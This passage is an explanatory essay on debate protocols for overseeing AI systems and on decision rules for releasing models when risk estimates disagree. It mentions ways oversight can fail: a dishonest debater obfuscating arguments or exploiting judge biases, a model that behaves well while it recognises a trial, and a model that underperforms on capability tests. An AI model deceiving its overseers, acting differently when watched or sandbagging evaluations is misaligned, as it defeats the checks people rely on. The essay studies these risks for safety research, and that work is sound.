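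Dai also asked how anyone could check the error rate without an answer key. Irving suggested using larger expert teams, or raising ε until the AI system stops making progress on useful work and then lowering it a little. He acknowledged that the second option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest error rate that useful arguments can tolerate, which may be lower than people's actual error rate. If progress stops when ε reaches 2% but people are wrong 5% of the time, the protocol gives no guarantee.

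Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, wanted a richer model of human error, because people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. The rule can account for some of these errors by treating each wording of a question as a separate question. But the debaters write the wordings, so they could produce many that mislead people.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In the original form of recursive debate, Alice splits her claim into parts, Bob picks a part he thinks is false, and they repeat this until a person can judge what remains. Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that Bob may know that some part is false without knowing which one.

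Her example is a claim that a very large number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters can use a fast test to learn that the number is not prime, but no publicly known method finds the factors of such a number in a reasonable time. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains an actual factor. When Bob picks a range, she divides it again. If each round has ten parts, only one of which contains the flaw, and Bob can only guess, he has a one in a million chance of picking the flawed part in all of the first six rounds. Otherwise, the judge will correctly confirm that some small range contains no factor, and Alice will win.

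Barnes ran into this problem in experiments with human debaters, so it is not limited to mathematics. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, compare it to reviewing a program written as one giant function. The program probably contains many bugs, but even its author may not know where they are. An earlier solution required debaters to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check, which gave up most of the savings from debating only one part.

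### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, let Bob express uncertainty instead of naming the flaw. Alice is the *prover* and Bob the *estimator*. A debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob states the probability that the claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into parts, and Bob gives each part a probability. He can make one part's probability depend on whether earlier parts are true.
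3. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the whole claim was too high, too low or about right. She gains points if his probabilities for the parts imply an error in the direction she named, and loses points if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice picks one part, and the process repeats. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and Alice scores according to how far Bob's probability was from that answer and whether she named the right direction.

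Bob loses whatever Alice gains, and later rounds are worth more points.

In one example, Alice honestly claims that a medicine works, which is true if at least three of five trials are sound. All five are sound, but Bob gives the claim only a 30% chance of being true. If he then gives every trial nearly 100%, his numbers are inconsistent, and Alice gains about 0.7 times the points at stake in that round. To stay consistent, he has to cast doubt on the trials. The smallest change that works is to give a 70% chance that exactly three are unsound, without saying which. Each trial then has a 58% chance of being sound, which is 42 percentage points too low. Alice picks one trial and objects that 58% is too low. A person confirms that the trial is sound, and she gains 0.42 times the points at stake in the last round.

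An honest Alice can earn a positive expected score against any Bob, a result called *completeness*. This holds only if she knows the right answer to every part and small errors in the parts do not change the conclusion much.

*Soundness* covers the case in which Alice lies. Say she splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a part and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Saying "too high" doesn't help either. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't reliably tell from the truth, using computing power comparable to hers. So Alice gains almost nothing on average by lying, even if her argument is obfuscated.

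Several gaps remain between the soundness proof and a working system. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing it needs the true answers, so training would have to find the strategy some other way. The bound on Bob's computing power also grows exponentially with the number of parts, which makes it computationally demanding to give a claim a lot of redundant support in one round. And the guarantee is an average over many questions, so Alice could still benefit from lying on some of them.

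Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. If she knew which of the ten parts was false, she could pick one of the other nine and gain 0.1 every time. In the comments on the post, Irving said that giving Bob access to Alice's thoughts should prevent this if the two are similar models, but not if Alice is much stronger.

### Stability

*Stability* is the requirement that small errors in the parts not change the conclusion much. It is measured by ρ, which is how many times larger an error in the whole claim can be than the largest error in any part. In the medicine example, an error of 70 percentage points in the claim required errors of 42 points in the trials, so ρ is 70/42, or about 1.7.

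Now suppose Alice's argument is a chain of ten steps that all have to be true. Bob can justify 30% for the whole by saying there is a 70% chance that one step is wrong, without saying which. He then gives each step 93%, which is only 7 points too low, so ρ is 10. If each step is also a chain of ten, the error shrinks to 0.7 points in the next round and 0.07 in the one after. By the time a person judges the remaining claim, Bob's probability is almost right, so he loses almost nothing in that round for his original lie.

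Making later rounds worth more compensates for this, but it makes the reward for honesty a small part of the total score. If ρ is 4 and the debate has three levels of splitting, an honest Alice is guaranteed only 1/256 of the largest possible reward in the last round. Detecting such a small advantage in training would take many debates.

The July 2026 correction to the paper changed the definition of stability. The original definition used Bob's probability for each part given the outcomes of the earlier parts. If all of these were within a small margin of the truth, the probability of the whole claim had to be within half that margin. This does not cover cases where Bob says that several parts will fail together. If he claims a 7% chance that exactly three of the five trials are unsound, each trial's overall probability is only 4.2 points too low. But once one trial turns out to be unsound,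 he has to give the next a 50% chance, which is far outside any small margin. The corrected definition uses each part's overall probability and allows errors to grow by a factor of up to ρ from the parts to the whole. The correction also raises the rewards in each round to match.

Barnes, commenting on the original version, said that stability rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She also said that the protocol does not solve her original examples of obfuscation. The corrected definition is less strict about short chains, since four steps that must all hold have a ρ of 4. A long proof is still a poor fit, as is a safety case with many claims that must all hold. An honest Alice can fail to win with a correct argument of this kind, because Bob can spread a little doubt over every step.

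Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that Alice can make an argument stable by taking a majority vote over the evidence for each human answer it needs, if each answer has enough independent supporting evidence. With nine independent pieces of evidence that are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 98% of the time. The protocol can't detect a flaw that all nine share, and such a flaw would remove this gain.

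### What people still have to judge

In prover-estimator debate, a person gives a yes-or-no answer in the last round and never has to give a probability. People must also agree beforehand on how the subclaims determine the main claim. Without stability, a true claim may lose, but a false claim is no more likely to win. If Alice, the prover, relies on a majority vote to create stability, safety depends on someone correctly judging that the evidence is independent. As with safety cases, judging independence can be harder than judging each piece of evidence.

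The guarantees also assume that the last answer is correct. The commenter Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people tended to believe positively worded claims and reject negative ones. Alice writes the parts and picks which one to pursue, so she can exploit this bias. Bob could predict people's biased answers instead of the truth, but those answers may contradict each other, and Alice would then gain from the inconsistency.

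Irving replied that such a bias could make the result unsafe even if people answered every question in the full argument instead of using debate as a shortcut. He called it "a big issue" and pointed to protocols, such as his overwrite rule, that tolerate some systematic errors. Adding that rule to prover-estimator debate might help, but nobody has yet proved that the combination works. Meanwhile, the last round carries the most points, so a predictable human error there could easily outweigh the small reward for honesty.

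### Sampling parts instead of estimating probabilities

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer protocol that handles the same class of stable arguments without asking Bob for probabilities. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob then calculates ρ from the way the parts combine. If ρ is above an agreed limit, Alice loses. Otherwise, Bob picks a part at random, giving more weight to parts that matter more, and the debate continues on that part.

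For example, suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it. A paper picked at random from the 66 will be one of these about a quarter of the time, which corresponds to a ρ of about 4. If Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single false one could reverse the conclusion, so Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

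With a ρ of 4 and three levels, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each debate, so about 190 debates give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every paper at every level would take about 970,000 human answers. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, the guarantee holds for each question separately, and Bob's best strategy does not depend on Alice's. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if its only information about how people judge comes from their answers to questions. Long proofs still require many debates. When a chain of 1,000 steps is split ten ways at each of three levels, Bob has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching a lie per debate, no better than checking a step at random.

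Repeating the debate makes human errors matter more. Suppose Alice is honest, but people wrongly reject 1% of her final answers at random. Over 190 debates, she has an 85% chance of losing at least once. If one loss is enough to reject her claim, people could wrongly reject no more than about 1 in 10,000 answers if that chance is to stay below 2%. A developer could tolerate a few losses, but would then need more debates to distinguish an honest Alice from a dishonest one.

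ρ is directly connected to Irving's ε. If an argument's conclusion still holds when any 5% of the answers it uses are wrong, its ρ is at most 20. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) calls this property ε-robustness, and *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) uses it to let a single AI system prove its answer without an opponent. Counting only the answers that an argument uses avoids Dai's problem, because Bob can't concentrate the errors allowed across all possible questions in one argument. But a designer who wants protection from human error must still assume that people answer the questions in that argument well enough.

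### A first experiment

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report the first full test of prover-estimator debate with trained language models. They trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to debate reading-comprehension questions, with larger AI models in place of the human judge. They trained the estimator to improve its Brier score.

The estimator did not become reliably better calibrated. In the main experiment with the smallest model, its accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed from its original behaviour. In a sample debate from a 3-billion-parameter model, the parts had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50% even though it could read the passage.

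Guan and Hou conclude that rewards that favour honesty in theory may not produce it in practice, and that the models' small size does not fully explain this. Their experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second, because a model that can't split a claim into relevant parts never reaches the situation the theory describes. They also acknowledge that their debates were short and that they did not measure obfuscation. They propose training an estimator until it is well calibrated, then holding it fixed while the prover learns.

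Barnes would like experiments in which well-trained human judges study each question in depth, to test whether debate gets the right answer very reliably rather than whether it slightly beats another method. Irving agreed, and said that most experiments since Barnes's had been too small or too shallow to detect obfuscated arguments.

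## Making a decision when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Even if a protocol tolerates a judge's mistakes, people may still have to decide what to do when a probability is disputed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists an unsolved question about which decision methods suit a release when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify. Several decision rules exist, and they can lead to different decisions in the same case.

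Suppose a company can release a new model or hold it back. If the model is sound, releasing it is worth $1 billion to society. If it has a hidden flaw, a full release will do enough harm to cause a net loss of $99 billion. Three experts put the chance of a flaw at 0.2%, 0.5% and 3%, and weeks of discussion have not brought their estimates closer.

### The break-even probability

*Break-even analysis* starts from the stakes. If the chance of a flaw is p, releasing the model is worth, in billions of dollars,

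(1 − p) × 1 − p × 99 = 1 − 100p.

This is zero when p is 1%, so the company should release the model if the chance is below 1% and hold it back if the chance is higher. In general, the break-even probability is the benefit divided by the sum of the benefit and the loss. The experts only have to agree on whether the chance is above or below 1%. The first two don't need to settle whether it is 0.2% or 0.5%, because only the third expert's reasons could change the decision.

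The break-even probability is only as reliable as the estimates of the stakes. If the loss could be anywhere from $20 billion to $500 billion, the break-even probability could be anywhere from about 5% down to 0.2%, a range that includes all three experts' estimates.

For the largest decisions, the choice of what to value can matter more than the probability. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate the highest chance of immediate human extinction that a planner should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. The answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is above 1, even unlimited wealth has limited value, so it cannot justify much risk.

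Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the remaining years of life of people alive today. He assumes an average of 40 more years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it if all goes well. If p is the probability that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy as long as (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40.

| What the decision-maker counts | Break-even chance of extinction |
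|---|---|
| Life expectancy, if success raises it from 40 to 1,400 years (Bostrom) | 97% |
| Life expectancy, if success raises it from 40 to 60 years (Bostrom) | 33% |
| Consumption, with risk aversion of 1 (Growiec and Prettner) | 45% |
| Consumption, with risk aversion of 1.5 (Growiec and Prettner) | 0.28% |
| Consumption, with risk aversion of 2 (Growiec and Prettner) | 0.001% |

Bostrom's break-even point covers only one goal, so it isn't a recommendation. At a 96% risk, his average rises to 56 years, but everyone almost certainly dies at once. His calculation also leaves out future generations.

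In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimates of extinction caused by AI were 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. None of the break-even points in the table lies between those two numbers, so switching from one group's estimate to the other's would not change the decision in any row. Changing the coefficient of risk aversion from 1 to 1.5 would. (The comparison is rough, because the tournament's estimates include the chance that nobody builds such an AI.)

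A developer's break-even point can also differ from society's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two developers in a race, both of which would suffer from a disaster that either one caused. Suppose deployment costs $10 billion and has a 10% chance of a disaster that would cost each developer $1 trillion. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 80% of a prize and the loser gets 20%. Deploying is profitable on average only if the prize is worth more than $153 billion. But a developer that expects its rival to deploy will suffer any disaster whether or not it deploys first, so the disaster's cost doesn't affect which option is better. Deploying first is then better for any prize above $19 billion. Between those two values, such a developer deploys at an expected loss, and a better estimate of the risk would barely change its choice.

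### Deciding with a range

The company could also keep the experts' whole range, 0.2% to 3%, instead of choosing one number from it. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) uses such *interval probabilities* to express uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a more general version, in which a person's credence is a set of probabilities and she updates each one separately when evidence arrives. If the company chose a range from 0% to 100% to be as modest as possible, no evidence could narrow it, because 0% and 100% stay the same after any update.

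Across the experts' range, the expected value of releasing the model runs from a gain of $0.8 billion to a loss of $2 billion. A cautious company assumes the worst value and holds the model back. Conservative Bayesian inference, margins below a risk threshold and the overwrite rule in debate all apply a similar idea. This worst-case rule protects against any error within the range, but it can be too cautious. If the chance of a flaw is really 0.2%, the company gives up an expected $0.8 billion. The rule also lets the most pessimistic expert determine the decision, even if she was careless.

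The worst-case rule can lead to absurd choices when it is applied to decisions one at a time. Suppose the chance of some event is between 10% and 90%. One bet wins $15 if the event happens and loses $10 if it doesn't, and a second bet does the reverse. In its worst case, each bet loses $7.50 on average, so the rule rejects both, although together they pay $5 whatever happens. A committee could make the same mistake by separately rejecting two safeguards that protect against opposite kinds of failure.

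A less cautious rule is *maximality*. As *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* explains, it ranks one option above another only if the first is better under every probability in the set. Releasing the model is better than holding it back if the probability is 0.2% but worse if it is 3%, so maximality permits either choice. This doesn't settle the company's decision unless it can find a third option.

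### Belief and plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, argues that a single probability mixes randomness with ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die. You have seen only three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. *Belief* is the strength of the evidence for a claim. You know of one star among six sides, so your Belief in rolling a star is 1/6. *Plausibility* is what remains after you remove the evidence against the claim. Two sides are certainly blank, so the Plausibility of a star is 4/6. If you assume that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones, the probability of a star is 1/3.

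Lohn suggests that experts state three numbers that add up to 1: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), their certainty that it won't (N) and their ignorance (I). For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, and Plausibility is C + I. Lohn calculates probability as C / (C + N), which gives the star 33%. Splitting the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes would give it 42%.

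A triplet can show what a disagreement is about. Suppose sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and a concerned group puts it at 25%. The sceptics' triplet could be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. Both groups would have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and would disagree only about the evidence against it and how much is unknown. This is only a mathematical possibility, because no one has asked such groups for triplets.

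Combining several experts' triplets is harder. Lohn considers two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, the experts don't contradict each other. If they represent certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the conflicting part of their views is 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. *Dempster's rule* discards this conflict and scales up what remains, while *Yager's rule* counts it as ignorance.

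| What the experts think about the rest | Rule | Combined Belief | Combined Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know | Either | 32% | 100% |
| No catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| No catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Dempster's rule can give strange results when sources conflict strongly. In an example by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, and another is 99% sure that the patient has concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis that both consider possible, so the rule gives it 100%. Yager's rule avoids this by assigning 99.99% to ignorance, which is more sensible but gives the doctors little help.

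Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent. If ten experts each have a 5% Belief in catastrophe and are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 40%. If all ten got their 5% from the same paper, the combined Belief should stay at 5%. For experts who interpret the same evidence differently, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works much like an average. Someone still has to judge how much the evidence overlaps.

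The triplets don't settle the release decision either. The expert who said 0.5% might have the triplet [0.002, 0.4, 0.598]. Her Belief in a flaw is 0.2%, below the break-even point of 1%, but the Plausibility of a flaw is 60%, far above it. A company that acts on Plausibility will hold back almost anything new, while acting on Belief will lead it to release almost anything for which nobody has yet found evidence of harm.

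Lohn acknowledges that the combination rules can produce strange results, and that people may estimate Belief and Plausibility less accurately than probabilities because they have had less practice. He mainly wants to communicate risk better. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Those two questions seem worth asking even if nobody combines the answers with a formula.

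### Comparisons instead of numbers

People may be able to say which of two releases is riskier even when they can't give a probability for either. Distorted probabilities still rank releases correctly if the distortion preserves their order, as the straight-line distortion described earlier does. If one version of the model is both safer and more useful than another, the company can choose it without knowing any probability.

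A ranking doesn't show whether the best option is safe enough. One remedy is to add an event with a known probability to the ranking, such as drawing the only red ball from a bag of 100. Experts can then say whether a flaw in the model is more or less likely than that draw, and break-even analysis requires only this comparison.

Companies often compare a new model with one already in use. This is easier, but risk can build up unnoticed. If a company accepts each model because it is only 1.3 times as risky as the last, the tenth successor will be about 14 times as risky as the original. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* raises a related concern that measures of the risk one model adds may miss how risk accumulates across many models.

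### Triggers that need no probability of harm

When a model is ready, a company can apply a capability threshold without estimating the chance of harm. For AI that speeds up AI research, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a threshold based on the measured rate of progress. A company would reach it if its models improved at least five times faster than an earlier trend for at least three months.

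Anterola and colleagues measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On Anthropic's version of the index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 about four and a half months later. That is a rate of 43.6 points per year, 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. Mythos Preview would have needed to score about 175 to reach the trigger.

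Choosing the factor of five takes judgment. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress over a year. Anterola and colleagues treat the two thresholds as equivalent because both amount to one extra year of progress. But a company that progressed at 2.7 times the trend for a year would gain 1.7 extra years of progress without ever reaching the factor of five.

People also have to choose the baseline. If they update it every year, steady acceleration may never count as a break from the trend. They then have to decide whether AI caused the acceleration, because Anthropic's wording requires that to be at least plausible. A company could delay a release to lower its measured rate. The trigger also responds late, because it measures progress made before the newest model could contribute.

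Companies also fall back on judgment when test results are unclear. As a precaution, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed a threshold for biological weapons, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5. A company that does this has judged that the dangerous ability is likely enough to act on, without saying how likely.

### Releasing in stages

A doctor who is unsure whether to treat a patient can often run a test first. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two threshold probabilities of disease for this choice. The doctor should neither test nor treat below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only between the two.

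The same reasoning applies to a limited release. Suppose the company first runs a trial with vetted users, which costs $100 million, and releases the model to everyone only if the trial reveals no flaw. If the model has a flaw, the trial has an 80% chance of revealing it through minor incidents, before it can cause serious harm. For example, if a flawed model causes a minor incident once in 2,000 uses, the trial needs about 3,200 uses to reach that 80% chance.

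| Expert's chance of a flaw | Value of releasing now | Value of a trial first | Chance of a flaw after a clean trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | $0.80 billion | $0.86 billion | 0.04% |
| 0.5% | $0.50 billion | $0.80 billion | 0.10% |
| 3% | −$2.00 billion | $0.28 billion | 0.61% |

The trial is the best option for any chance of a flaw between 0.13% and 4.3%, so all three experts should support it even though they disagree about an immediate release. Maximality did not settle the choice before, but now it leads to the trial. After a clean trial, all three experts would put the chance of a flaw below the break-even point of 1%.

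These results depend on the 80% chance that the trial would reveal a flaw if there were one, which is a human judgment. The real chance could be lower, because vetted users may not try what criminals would, and a model that can recognise a trial may behave well until it ends. If the trial has only a 20% chance of revealing a flaw, the third expert should still put the chance of a flaw at 2.4% after a clean trial, and should oppose the release.

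A trial also doesn't help if the first failure is the catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner argue that aligning a transformative AI is hard partly because there is little room for trial and error, since people could not correct the AI once it had taken control. Staged release is much better suited to the risk of ordinary cybercrime than to that of biological weapons, because cybercrime incidents are frequent and people can recover from most of them.

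Bostrom suggests moving quickly to the point where superintelligence is possible and then pausing briefly before full deployment, so that researchers can work on safety with the actual system. In his model, the best delay is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly. If progress is fast, a short wait is enough, and if there is almost none, waiting usually gains little. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

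### Should policy use such numbers at all?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of extinction risk from AI. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid from thousands of small impacts and the laws of physics. There are no past cases of extinction caused by AI and no reliable theory of it, so they call the estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". Governments must justify restricting people's freedom, and Narayanan and Kapoor do not consider an unexplained guess a justification. They do not object to forecasting as research or to private use by companies.

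They also argue that a forecaster's record can't show whether she overestimates rare events. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and the other does the same except that she never answers below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, showing that the first is better would take about 100 million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

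Those figures are so large because few of the events are rare. If the second forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of 500 independent events whose true chance was 0.1%, the chance that none happened would be 61%, compared with 0.7% if she were right. A few hundred rare events can therefore reveal the error. It is harder to find hundreds of events that resemble an AI catastrophe closely enough for the result to apply to one.

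Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to be powerful are more likely to study or forecast it. They set aside reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions. But the tournament's participants, including the superforecasters, expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. That error would tend to make estimates of the danger too low, so the direction of any overall bias is unclear.

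Another worry is that enormous stakes can justify drastic measures at almost any probability, as in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* replies that people who work on AI safety give estimates such as 10% or 50%, which are ordinary probabilities. This answers the objection that they rely on tiny probabilities, but a critic could still object that nobody can justify the 10%.

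Other critics object mainly to combining everything into one number. The Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* accepts probabilities that people can check against outcomes, and favors estimating measurable things, such as how often current alignment techniques fail. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends at least separating the risk of building superintelligence soon with present methods from the overall risk, which also depends on how competently humanity responds. *Dark Speculation* (2025) objects more fundamentally that assigning probabilities requires a list of possible events, and that AI may cause harms nobody has imagined.

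The main argument for using numbers is that a decision implies a judgment about probability whether or not anyone states it. In the running example, a company that releases the model to everyone without a trial is acting as if the chance of a flaw were below about 0.13%, because above that a trial would be better. If the company describes the risk only as "speculative", nobody can compare its judgment with the evidence or with what it said about the previous model. The philosopher Richard Chappell argues in *Refusing to quantify is refusing to think about trade-offs* that people who refuse to quantify something are in effect refusing to consider it. A commenter thought this unfair because critics are often objecting to how earlier attempts at precision turned out.

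Narayanan and Kapoor's advice also depends on unstated probabilities. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it.

They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help even if the risk is negligible. The same reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. The trial in the running example passes both tests, and looking for such options seems the best response to a disputed probability. But sometimes no such option exists, as when a government must either permit or ban a technology it cannot test safely. It must then judge whether the risk is above or below the break-even point, and citizens can challenge that judgment more easily if the government publishes the number and its reasons.

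### How the rules cope with each kind of error

The table assumes that people apply each rule honestly, except in the last column, where a person or an AI system tries to influence the result.

| Rule | Noise | Shared bias | Targeted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-even analysis | Matters only near the break-even point | Matters only if it moves the estimate across the break-even point | Someone who knows the break-even point can aim just past it |
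| Worst value in a range | Widens the range and adds caution | Protects only if the range includes the truth | One extreme answer can block a release; wrongly approving one requires every answer to be too low |
| Belief and Plausibility | Effect depends on the combination rule | Grows with each expert wrongly treated as independent | An advocate can choose the rule, or the share of ignorance, that suits her |
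| Comparisons | Averages out over many comparisons | Harmless if it affects all options equally | An advocate can choose a risky reference that makes the new model look safe |
| Triggers without a probability of harm | Repeated tests reduce it | Enters when people set the trigger | A developer can train for the test or delay a release; a model can underperform |
| Staged release | More uses reduce it | Observed incidents can correct it, if the harm is reversible | Fails if attackers wait or the model behaves differently during the trial |
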